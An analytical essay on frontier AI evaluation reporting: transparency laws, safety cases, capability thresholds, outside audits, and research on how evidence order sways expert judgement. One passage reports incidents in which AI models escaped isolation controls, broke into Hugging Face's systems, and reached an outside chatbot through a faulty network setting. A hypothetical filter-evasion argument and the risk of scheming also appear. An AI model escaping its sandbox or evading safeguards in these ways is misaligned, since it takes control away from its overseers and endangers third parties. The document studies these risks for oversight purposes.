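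The Code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. STREAM asks for only a single example question. Random selection also prevents a developer from picking the mildest answers. But these samples go to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summarised version of the developer's report, only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the Code doesn't prescribe an order or require the summary to include the most worrying result.

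California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, and they can include it in a system card. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law doesn't specify how long these summaries should be, where they should appear or what should come first.

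SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This could apply to a summary that contradicts the body of a report, but probably not to an accurate report that puts the worst result on page 150.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, so developers do not yet have duties under it. It doesn't set the order of a report's contents either.

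### When a complete report describes a poor test

Reuel and colleagues raise the main objection to their own project, which is that developers may present a high completeness score as proof that a test was good, when it shows only that the test was documented. They call this "safetywashing". To discourage it, their platform gives no grades or pass marks, but they accept that they can't fully prevent it.

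One of their examples shows how a single figure could easily mislead a reader about how well results are documented. The platform has information for 26 of 28 fields about MMLU-Pro, a widely used test of knowledge and reasoning, but 98% of the scores that developers and evaluators have reported on that test lack at least one setting needed to repeat it.

The other schemes have the same weakness. Under Audit Cards, an evaluator who states that nobody reviewed the work, and justifies this, gets full marks for that item. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can satisfy STREAM even if its tests are "highly flawed", and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. CONSORT's developers give a similar warning about trials. A developer could still advertise full marks on its launch page, where few readers would know about these warnings.

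Supporters can reply that a complete report at least exposes a poor test. If a developer has to disclose that it asked 30 questions once and never compared the answers with experts', critics can object to flaws they might otherwise not know about. I find this convincing for readers who know what a good test looks like, but others may get much less from a complete report. The experts Staufer and colleagues interviewed thought auditors used evaluation reports more than policymakers did, and that policymakers often read them only at a high level.

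For those readers, a list of what is missing would be safer than a total. They could easily mistake 26 out of 28 for a good mark, whereas an entry such as "no comparison with human experts" clearly identifies a shortcoming. Outside auditing could address the quality of the tests themselves, which no reporting rule does.

Rules can also change what developers measure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of AI evaluators, warns that overly rigid approaches "risk encouraging gaming or limiting innovation". If a regulator reserved the top of every report for one virology score, developers would have a reason to improve that score even if doing so didn't make their models safer.

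A more flexible rule could require the summary to include whichever result worried the testers most. This would be harder to game and would still make sense when the tests changed. But if the developer's managers chose the result, they could pick a mild one, so the testers should make the choice and the developer should not be able to change it.

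## The case that thresholds, arguments and independence matter more than layout

Even if a rule makes a developer put its most worrying result at the top of page one, someone still has to decide what that result means for the release. Some people think this decision deserves far more attention than the report's layout. They want developers to announce before testing which results would block a release, explain what each test shows about the danger, and let outsiders check the work. If a developer does all of this, the order of its report has little effect on the release decision, while a better layout without any of these steps makes a badly founded decision easier to read but doesn't improve it.

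Suppose a developer has promised to hold back any model that completes more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks, and its new model completes 62%. The model stays unreleased whether the board reads that figure in the report's first sentence or on page 150.

A fixed limit restricts the effect of presentation even when the board has to estimate the model's ability from mixed evidence. Suppose the limit is 50% and a reassuring summary lowers the board's estimate by five percentage points. The summary changes the decision only for models that the board would otherwise have put between 50% and 55%. Without a limit, any shift in the board's impression could change the decision.

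### How a high score became a claim of safety

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, criticised how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used their dangerous-capability evaluations. He said the companies reported results that often looked strong and concluded that their models were not too dangerous, mostly without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

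OpenAI's hacking tests illustrate the problem of a missing threshold. Its Deep Research model, without internet access, solved 70% of the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its models lacked dangerous hacking abilities, partly because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at challenges of this kind. It did not say what score would have been sufficient, so readers cannot judge whether the 70% supports that conclusion. OpenAI also reported that its models could not break into realistic simulated networks unless testers gave them code for the solution. That result supports the conclusion better, but it does not explain why 70% was insufficient.

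In biology, o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four tests, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought the model was still below its "High" threshold. Stein-Perlman was less critical of Google's hacking results, which were low enough to suggest safety even though Google had not said what results would change its conclusion.

Some of the scores were also doubtful. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, but got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts. Displaying the 0.15 more prominently would not have helped readers. Anthropic scored one Claude model at 0.21 on a set of research tasks, while METR had scored the same model at 0.51, although Anthropic cautioned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

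Stein-Perlman also doubted that evaluation results had much influence on releases, because the companies' safety policies were so vague. If so, evaluation reports hardly affect deployment decisions, however they are laid out.

The companies changed their claims within months. By late summer 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all accepted that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities. They now argued that the models were safe because automated filters, called classifiers, blocked dangerous answers and because the models were secured against theft. Stein-Perlman thought that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published decent evidence that their filters were robust, but that Google had disclosed almost nothing about its safeguards and that xAI's claims were dubious.

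This change affects which part of a report readers most need to check. A high score contradicts a developer's argument that its model is incapable of something, but if the developer relies on safeguards instead, the same score is compatible with a safe release, and the important evidence is about the filters. The most extreme case is OpenAI's Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for hacking. The company believes Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. No capability score could make that model look safe, so the case for releasing it has to rest on the safeguards.

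Poorly supported claims are common in more ordinary documentation too. In *From Claims to Compliance* (2026), Mahule rated 412 claims from 68 Hugging Face model cards and 24 reports from HELM, a project that puts many models through the same tests. Of the safety claims, 26.3% were well supported and 28.1% were unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Across all claims, including those about alignment and evaluation, the figures were 38.1% and 20.1%. Few of these documents resemble a 150-page system card. An unsubstantiated claim can still be true, but readers can't tell whether it is, wherever it appears on the page.

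### How a safety case works

A safety case supplies the step that Stein-Perlman found missing. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides it into a scope, an objective, arguments and evidence. The developer states a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. The developer should also look for defeaters, which are reasons the claim might be false or the evidence might not support it.

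For example, suppose a developer claims that releasing its model to the public won't give a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. Its experts think a novice would need about 20 detailed answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops almost all dangerous requests | It missed 4 of 1,000 disguised requests | Someone finds a wording that always gets through |
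| The company closes an account before its user learns much | It closes accounts after 50 blocked requests, which lets through about 0.2 answers | One person opens 100 accounts |
| Nobody can run the model without the filter | Security testers failed to copy the model | An employee takes a copy |

A system card might report only that the filter blocked 99.6% of dangerous requests, and most readers would find that impressive in any layout. The argument makes the weakness easier to see. Someone with 100 accounts would get about 20 answers, which is enough, even if the filter worked as well as it did in testing. A wording that always got through would be worse, because the filter would never block the user and the developer would never close the account. To keep the claim, the developer would have to show that it could detect linked accounts and new wordings.

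Two incidents undermined the claim that OpenAI's research models can't reach the internet. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, its models got around their isolation controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a faulty network setting to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers.

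OpenAI began to build safety cases into its own process that autumn. In late September, it called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it acknowledged that a rigorous case becomes harder to write with each new level of capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before they move to the next stage, and OpenAI will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. Weak evidence can therefore block a decision, which is what supporters of safety cases most want. But OpenAI's own staff carry out the review, and the evidence required at this stage may still fall well short of aviation safety cases.

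*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) discusses a scheme in which a company would have to halt development if outside auditors found its safety case unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" under heavy pressure to let development continue, so companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also thinks that blocking only dangerous releases could come too late, because stopping may take longer than expected.

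This is a serious objection to treating a finished safety case as proof, but a weaker one to using safety cases to find mistakes. In the invented example, writing down the argument exposed the problem with multiple accounts, and the developer could fix it without proving that the whole system was safe.

### Testing whether decision-makers understand the argument

A sound argument is of limited use if the people who approve the release can't follow it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing the decision-maker's understanding as well as the argument. In the past, a good safety case was evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this is no longer true, because staff work under greater time pressure and AI can produce a coherent document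 that nobody fully understands.

Under their proposal, the decision-maker prepares a personal statement, structured as a small safety case, whose main claim is that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and why the decision is framed that way. For each, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. They also list anything they don't understand and whether it matters.

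In the biological weapons example, an examiner could ask a director to explain why the company closes accounts after 50 blocked requests, then to predict what would happen if it raised the limit to 500. Each account would yield about two answers instead of 0.2, so an attacker would need only about ten accounts. A director who remembered only that the filter blocks 99.6% of requests would struggle to predict this. To challenge the argument, the director would have to suggest a defeater the developer had missed.

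If directors had to pass such a test before voting, a poor layout would slow them down but would be less likely to lead them into a mistake. A company could also use the test to help settle disputes about layout, by giving two groups of directors the same evidence in different orders and seeing which group made better predictions.

This is still a proposal. Barrett and colleagues considered a fictional robotics company that wants an AI coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They focused on the risk of scheming, in which the agent secretly pursues its own aims. They designed questions for the company's decision-maker but did not try them on anyone, so they don't know whether the questions can distinguish real understanding from good preparation. They also found that a company in this position would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, which frontier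 AI developers do not currently provide.

### Thresholds as decision rules

A capability threshold works as a decision rule when it links a finding to an action in advance. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires such safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it.

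These rules leave much more to judgment than a limit of 50% on a hacking test does. Staff write a Capabilities Report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and a Safeguards Report on the protections. The Safety Advisory Group reads both, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. The company has fixed what must follow a finding of High capability, but people still have to make that finding and decide how much protection is enough. When they can't rule out a dangerous capability, they also have to decide whether to apply the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

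A developer can also change the rule. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In 2025, shortly before Anthropic had to meet its security standard, it changed the standard to exclude many insiders from the attackers it promised to resist. Stein-Perlman presumed that Anthropic could not have met the earlier version.

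In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of safety policies by seven developers to study how often such changes happen and whether developers explain them. Of the 306 meaningful changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a set of non-binding recommendations. Developers also added 173 new commitments in the same revisions.

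For eight of the revisions, the developer published some account of what had changed. Zhu checked whether someone who read only that account would learn that a particular commitment had changed and in which direction. For 252 of 392 changes (64%), they would not. In about half of those cases, the developer had mentioned the general kind of commitment, for instance by announcing that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. If these count as disclosed, the undisclosed share falls to 30%. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% versus 52%).

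A change to one of Google DeepMind's thresholds shows why precise thresholds matter for release decisions. The threshold had covered models that substantially accelerate AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. When Google announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels, it removed that figure and compared the acceleration only with "historical rates". A board using the old version could at least ask whether research had doubled in speed. Now it has to decide what counts as substantial, which gives a reassuring summary much more room to influence the decision.

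The exact percentages are uncertain because AI models helped with the coding and ran the reliability checks, and no person besides Zhu coded the changes independently. The models agreed closely on which changes were meaningful, but less on whether a developer had announced them fully or only in part. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment is therefore better supported than the 64% figure. Zhu does not conclude that developers were hiding anything, because the people who write these accounts may simply describe a revision by its main themes.

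Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each meaningful change and its direction. A "redline", a copy of the policy with every edit marked, would meet this requirement. California requires large developers to justify a material change within 30 days, and signatories to the EU's Code must state how and why their policy changed, but neither rule requires a full list. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which it left 58 of 86 meaningful changes unannounced on the stricter count.

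### What outside reviewers can check

Outside checks matter more when developers judge whether they have crossed their own thresholds and can also move those thresholds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these checks as of the end of 2025 and found public reporting on them "sparse and inconsistent". Developers' system cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them, and often left out how the evaluators had tested the model. Most evaluators had the same access to a model as any customer. They usually worked under confidential contracts, and developers could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work.

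A reader who learns only that outsiders tested a model therefore knows very little. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to make the differences clear:

- At level 1, the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report was among the first examples.
- At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon.
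- Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

They also warn that an audit can be right about the product it covers and still mislead readers about the company. In OpenAI's July incident, for example, the model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. An audit limited to the company's public products could have missed that model and been entirely favourable.

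Outside testing has expanded since then. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it worked with a range of external testers. The protocols that OpenAI published in November for its on-site assessors cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, terms that developers had often kept confidential. These checks still depend on the developer agreeing to admit the assessors.

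### Arguments and audits also have a layout

People who think layout matters can accept most of this and reply that decision-makers also receive arguments and audits as documents. OpenAI's advisory group reads two reports before it applies a threshold. Directors who receive an outside audit may read only its first page, and a developer can reduce months of external work to one sentence in a summary. Brundage and colleagues themselves want a standard structure for audit reports, covering the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would give boards and executives the full text and let companies publish a shorter or redacted version, so someone would still have to decide what to leave out of the public version.

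Safety cases also invite confirmation bias, the habit of looking for support for what one already believes, because the writer starts with the claim that the system is safe and then gathers evidence for it. The best-known warning is the Nimrod Review of 2009, a British inquiry into the loss of a military aircraft, which criticised a safety case whose writers had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Directors who read a safety case from the top see the company's conclusion before the evidence, so the concerns about early verdicts apply to safety cases too.

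Looking for defeaters is the usual protection against this bias. Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues build on, includes a "negative view" of the argument alongside the positive one. But a defeater can only influence readers who see it. Anthropic's August Risk Report, for instance, put its warning about covert capabilities 40 pages after the claim it weakened. Readers could also miss the defeaters in a safety case that put them all in an appendix, however carefully the developer had looked for them.

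Presentation still matters when thresholds are fixed, because a small shift in judgement can change the outcome for a model close to the line. Such cases are likely to become common as models improve. When OpenAI released o3, it described its models as on the cusp of High biological capability. A board may depend heavily on a report when deciding about a model that close to a threshold, but it hardly needs one for a model far below every threshold.

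## Does the order of evidence change expert judgement?

In many experiments, order alone has moved experts' estimates by several percentage points, which could be enough to decide whether a model close to a threshold is released. Auditors and doctors who read the same facts in different orders have often reached different conclusions, usually giving more weight to what they read last. But these experiments mostly used short cases with a handful of facts, so they are better evidence of how people weigh a few conflicting findings than of how they read a system card.

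### The belief-adjustment model

Most of the experiments test the belief-adjustment model, which the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. They proposed that people who receive evidence bit by bit keep a running opinion and adjust it after each item:

new belief = old belief + weight × (value of the evidence − reference point)

- The belief is how strongly someone accepts a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).
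- The value of the evidence is how far that person thinks an item supports the claim, from −1 to +1. Two readers can give the same test result different values.
- The reference point is what the person compares the item with. Someone who asks only whether an item counts for or against the claim uses zero. Someone who is estimating a quantity may use the current estimate instead, so a score of 40% is a disappointment to a reader who expected 60%.
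- The weight is how much the item can move the belief. It depends on the current belief and on the person's sensitivity to that kind of evidence.

The weight is α × the old belief for bad news and β × (1 − the old belief) for good news. The sensitivities α and β range from 0 to 1, where 0 means the person ignores that kind of evidence.

Readers therefore give bad news more weight when they are more confident that a model is safe. Someone who is 90% sure has much more confidence to lose than someone who is 10% sure. Hogarth and Einhorn also had a psychological reason for this rule, which *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes as a contrast or surprise effect. A failed safety test surprises a confident reader more than a worried one, so the confident reader gives it more attention.

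### A worked example

Suppose a board member is 50% confident that a model is safe and then reads two findings. One is that the safeguards withstood a long series of attacks, which they rate at +0.6. The other is that an outside tester got past the safeguards, which they rate at −0.6. The reference point is zero, and they are fully sensitive to both kinds of news, so α and β are both 1.

| Step | Good news first | Bad news first |
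|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the first finding | 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Belief after the first finding | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.6 = 0.20 |
| Weight on the second finding | 0.80 | 1 − 0.20 = 0.80 |
| Final belief | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

In either order, the first finding moves the belief by 0.30 and the second moves it by 0.48. A board member who weighed the two findings against each other before revising their belief would have stayed at 0.50, because the findings cancel out.

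The gap between the two final beliefs is 0.36. With one good and one bad finding, the gap equals α × β × the size of the good news × the size of the bad news, whatever the starting belief. The gap therefore grows as the findings conflict more sharply, which *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) confirmed in experiments. If both findings point the same way, order makes no difference. Two bad findings, for example, each remove a fixed fraction of the remaining confidence, so the total removed is the same in either order.

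Assuming full sensitivity also exaggerates the effect. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez (2005), in *El modelo de revisión de creencias como aproximación psicológica*, estimated α at 0.43 and β at 0.45 for one group of Spanish auditors. With those figures, the gap in the example shrinks from 36 points to about 7.

### Short and long series

The example assumes that the board member forms a new opinion after each finding. For someone who waits until the end, Hogarth and Einhorn expected the effect of order to depend on how hard it is to consider the evidence together. With a few simple items, the person starts from the earliest evidence and adjusts once for the rest, so early evidence weighs most. With complex items, the person can't hold everything in mind at once and goes back to adjusting step by step, so the latest evidence weighs most.

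In a long series, they expected a push towards primacy however people respond. Readers get tired, and each new item is a smaller share of everything they have read. Pietsch and Messier (2017), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Belief Revision in Accounting*, summarise the predictions for a mixture of good and bad news:

| Evidence | Judging after each item | Judging only at the end |
|---|---|---|
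| Short series, simple items | Recency | Primacy |
| Short series, complex items | Recency | Recency |
| Long series | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

Complexity here means both how much information each item contains and how unfamiliar the task is, which makes one part of the model hard to refute. If people who judge only at the end show recency, a supporter can reply that they must have found the task complex.

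### Experiments with auditors

Auditors suit this kind of experiment because they collect evidence over weeks and much of it conflicts. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel (1990), in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, ran four experiments with 251 experienced auditors, using detailed audit scenarios. When all the evidence was good, or all of it was bad, order made no significant difference. The other two experiments mixed good and bad evidence in series of two or four items. Auditors who judged after each item gave more weight to later evidence in both experiments, while those who judged only at the end did so in one.

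In several later experiments, auditors judged whether a struggling company could stay in business. This task is fairly similar to a release decision, because the auditor must estimate a future risk from mixed evidence and then choose from a few possible opinions.

Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez ran an experiment with 81 practising auditors, averaging 16 years in the profession, and 104 postgraduate auditing students. Participants read the accounts of a fictional drinks company that was losing money, and learned that outside advisers put its chance of surviving the next year at 45%. They then read four more items on separate sheets, two reassuring and two worrying, and estimated the company's chance of survival after each. Finally, they chose whether to give a clean opinion, give a qualified opinion that warned readers about the company's future, or decline to give an opinion because of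 the uncertainty.

| Result | Bad news last | Good news last |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' final estimate of survival | 29% | 51% |
| Students' final estimate of survival | 24% | 57% |
| Auditors who gave a clean opinion | 1 of 42 | 4 of 39 |
| Auditors who gave a qualified opinion | 36 of 42 | 34 of 39 |
| Auditors who declined to give an opinion | 5 of 42 | 1 of 39 |

The auditors all read the same four sheets, but their estimates differed by 22 points depending on the order. Order had much less effect on their decisions. About 86% chose a qualified opinion in either order, and the difference in opinions was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled two versions of the experiment. Order affected the students' decisions more. Of the students who read the bad news last, 12 of 42 declined to give an opinion, compared with 5 of 62 who read it first.

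Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez review earlier studies of the same task, which also disagree about whether order affects decisions. Stephen Asare found in 1992 that auditors who read the negative evidence last were more likely to qualify their opinion. In the same year, William Messier found that order changed auditors' estimates of a company's survival but not their stated likelihood of issuing a qualified report. An experiment that measures only estimates can therefore make order look more important to decisions than it is.

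A system card gives readers all the evidence at once, so it matters whether recency occurs in that format. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, tested two formats on the same kind of task, with a total of 253 experienced auditors from one large firm in Germany. Recency appeared both when auditors updated their opinion step by step and when they could consider all the evidence together at the end.

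### Primacy, and studies that found no effect

Not every audit experiment found recency. In 1999, Brenda Anderson and Mario Maletta gave auditors a task about a company's sales and the money its customers owed. Some auditors learned that the accounts had a low risk of error, and others that the risk was high. *Order Effects And The Audit Materiality Revision Choice* (Brown, 2009) reports that in the low-risk case, auditors who read bad news first gave too little weight to the good news that followed. This primacy effect, in which early evidence counts most, disappeared in the high-risk case.

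The likely explanation is that people stop reading carefully sooner when they think little is at stake. A board that already regards a model as routine might likewise pay less attention to the later chapters of its system card. But Brown looked for the same pattern in a different audit task and found a recency effect at both levels of risk.

*An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments* (Monroe and Ng, 2000) found no order effect among 70 auditors who judged how prone a company's accounts were to error. Their judgements seemed to lean towards caution whichever evidence came first. Monroe and Ng suggest that auditors know that underestimating this risk when planning an audit can have serious consequences. A release board that was equally worried about missing a danger might also be less affected by order, but a board that was more worried about missing a launch date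 would not have this protection.

The model predicts a push towards primacy when people read a long series of evidence. Pietsch and Messier cite three studies in which non-professional investors read a long series of company news, and all three found recency instead. Pietsch and Messier think the news items were too simple to tire anyone. They may be right, but the model still has the least support for long series, which are the case most like a system card.

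### Doctors and patients

Doctors also gave more weight to what they read last. In *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (1998), Bergus, Chapman and colleagues sent 400 family physicians a short case about a young woman with painful urination and received usable answers from 315. Her history and physical examination suggested a urinary tract infection, while her laboratory results did not, and two groups of physicians read this information in different orders. Both groups put the probability of infection at about 67% after reading only her complaint. The group that then read the history first and the laboratory results last ended at 50.9%, while the group that read the laboratory results first ended at 59.1%.

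The family physicians' 8-point gap is smaller than the Spanish auditors' 22 points, but it is probably the best evidence that familiarity with a task does not remove the effect, because these physicians see this complaint all the time.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, used a less routine case. A patient with a history of lung cancer had new neurological symptoms that had passed, and a normal brain scan. Physicians estimated how likely it was that the cause was a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply) or a brain tumour. They thought the attack less likely when they read about the cancer last. The effect was the same for more and less experienced physicians. It also appeared when physicians gave a single estimate at the end, where Chapman and colleagues say the model predicts primacy (more weight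 on early information). A supporter of the model could argue that the case was complex, although the physicians read only a short vignette about one patient.

In a similar experiment, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues found that physicians gave much less weight to a patient's past medical history when they read it first (*Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*). Physicians who read the history first and those who read it later reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis. Case reports usually begin with background information, as system cards often do.

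Patients are less expert, but their choice is more like a release decision because they have to weigh benefits against risks. Bergus and Levin (2002), in *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, gave 685 people in doctors' waiting rooms a brochure about one of three treatments for a narrowed artery in the neck. For aspirin, a low-risk treatment, reading about the risks lowered people's ratings by 10.9 points out of 100 if they had already read about the benefits, and by 5.2 points if they had not. People who read the risks last also had less than half the odds of consenting.

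Order made no difference for two kinds of high-risk surgery. This suggests that people read more carefully when a treatment sounds dangerous, much as Anderson and Maletta's auditors did when the risk was high. Order may therefore matter less in reports on the most alarming models than in reports on models that a developer presents as a modest update. The people who were influenced by order also reported that the treatment's risk had played a smaller part in their decision, so readers may not notice when a warning's position affects them.

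### Does experience help?

The evidence is mixed on whether experience would protect a company's directors and evaluators from order effects. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors. Guiral Contreras and Esteo Sánchez found that neither professional registration nor years of experience explained their results, although the students' estimates did differ more between the two orders. In Brown's study, the most experienced group, managers and partners, showed the largest order effect in deciding whether to raise the size of error they would tolerate in a company's accounts, although Brown had expected them to show none.

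In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts found that experienced tax advisers were affected by the order of evidence but not by the client's preferences, while the reverse was true of inexperienced advisers. An experienced director might therefore resist pressure to launch and still give too much weight to the last chapter of an evaluation report.

Training has not helped much either. In the 1993 experiments on conflicting evidence, participants still gave later evidence more weight after training to help them understand the task. In *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010), participants practised deciding whether planes were hostile or commercial from two clues, the route and an identification signal. They could learn from many examples how well each clue predicted the answer, but the order of the clues still affected their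 later judgements.

One explanation is that the recency effect depends more on how much effort people make than on how much they know. Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington reached this conclusion for short series of evidence in their literature review, *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005). An expert who reads quickly and updates as they go can fully understand each result and still give the last one too much weight. If so, procedures that make release board members reconsider the evidence should reduce the effect more than choosing members with longer careers.

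### What reduced the effect

Requiring written reasons is one of the best-supported ways to reduce order effects. In a 1996 experiment, Barry Cushing and Sunita Ahlawat asked auditors to judge whether a company would survive, and told half of them that they would have to write a memo explaining their decision. The other half showed strong recency, giving more weight to the evidence they saw last. The effect was not significant in the memo group.

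Jane Kennedy's 1993 study tested a related method by telling some participants that a committee would examine their answers and could ask them to justify each one. This reduced the order effect among students but made no difference to experienced auditors, who, according to Pietsch and Messier, had shown no recency effect to begin with. Kennedy's participants judged only at the end, and the auditors knew the task well, which may have helped them weigh all the evidence together.

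Dating the evidence can also reduce recency. *"Order Effects" Revisited* describes an experiment in which auditors assessed whether a company could continue in business. Adding dates made no difference when the auditors read the evidence in chronological order. When the order on the page differed from the order of events, the auditors paid attention to the dates, and this significantly reduced recency. They also chose opinions that matched the trend over time.

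Evaluators could use this directly, since some conflicts between test results are really changes over time. If testers broke through a safeguard in May but failed in June, after the developer had repaired it, the June result should count for more wherever it appears in the report. Without dates and model versions, a reader who reaches the May result last might think the problem was still there.

Other methods have less evidence behind them:

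- Groups did better than individuals in a 1999 audit experiment by Ahlawat. Individuals showed recency and groups did not, perhaps because members between them could consider more of the evidence at once.
- Self-review, in which auditors go back over their own work, also reduced recency, according to Brown's summary of a 2002 study by Robert Ashton and Kennedy.
- Review by a superior is less certain to help. Messier and Tubbs expected a reviewer's experience to matter when order had already skewed a subordinate's judgement, but found only weak support for this.
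- A warning about memory reduced primacy among medical students. Curley, Young and colleagues (1988), in *Primacy effects in clinical judgments of contingency*, told them that they would have to recall how often each kind of case had occurred, which forced them to attend to the later cases. A less explicit version did not significantly help nursing students.

Koch and colleagues also found that recency varied with auditors' professional scepticism, which they measured with a questionnaire. When evidence arrived step by step, recency was weaker among auditors who scored highly on having a questioning mind, suspending judgement and searching for knowledge. When auditors saw all the evidence together, the more sceptical ones put in more effort, which reduced recency.

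### Time pressure

Release decisions can be rushed, but researchers know little about how time pressure affects order effects. Pietsch and Messier wrote in 2017 that nobody had studied this in auditing, so they derived predictions from research on stress and effort.

They expect a moderate deadline to improve judgement, because it makes people concentrate, and a severe one to worsen it. Anxious readers can no longer hold all the evidence in mind, so they go back to revising their judgement after each item and give the last one too much weight. In a long series, they may stop attending to later items, which would favour the earliest evidence. Under extreme pressure, people may ignore much of the evidence or choose almost at random.

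Related studies give these predictions some support. Steven Glover found in 1997 that time pressure helped auditors disregard irrelevant information. But Paul Coram and colleagues found in 2004 that auditors under time pressure were more likely to skip items they should have tested, though only when the risk of error was low. Anderson and Maletta's primacy effect also appeared when auditors expected few errors.

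Time pressure can also change whether people give more weight to good or bad news. In an experiment by Pietsch and Messier, amateur investors read an announcement containing both good and bad news about a company. Those under more time pressure valued its shares lower, apparently because they concentrated on the bad news. But people choosing candidates for a university programme under time pressure gave more weight to good news. Anne Edland suggested that people under pressure look for dangers when a choice affects them personally, and for advantages when it affects somebody else. A release decision affects both the board and the public, so it is hard to predict whether a deadline would draw more attention to the dangers or the advantages.

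### From four sheets of paper to a system card

A system card of a hundred pages or more differs from these experiments in ways the belief-adjustment model does not describe. The Spanish auditors considered one question and read four new items in a fixed order. A system card reports hundreds of results on several risks, and readers skip between them, so the page order is a poor guide to the order in which anyone reads the evidence.

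This limits what a developer can achieve by moving a chapter. Recency would give extra weight to the limitations near the end of Anthropic's August misalignment chapter if someone read it straight through, but not if they read the limitations first and then went back to check the safeguards. Just before a vote, a board is more likely to hear a briefing or a colleague's comment than to read a page of the report, so if recency affects release decisions, the order of the meeting may matter more than the order of the document.

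The model also has no separate place for a verdict on the first page. The simplest way to include one is to let it raise the reader's starting belief. Suppose the word "low" raises a director's confidence that a model is safe from 0.5 to 0.9, and the director then reads the bad finding from the worked example. With full sensitivity, confidence drops to 0.36, compared with 0.20 for a director who had not seen the verdict. The good finding then raises these figures to 0.74 and 0.68. The gap between the two directors has shrunk from 40 points to about 6, so on this view an early verdict soon loses most of its effect. With the Spanish auditors' lower sensitivities, more than half of the gap would remain after both findings.

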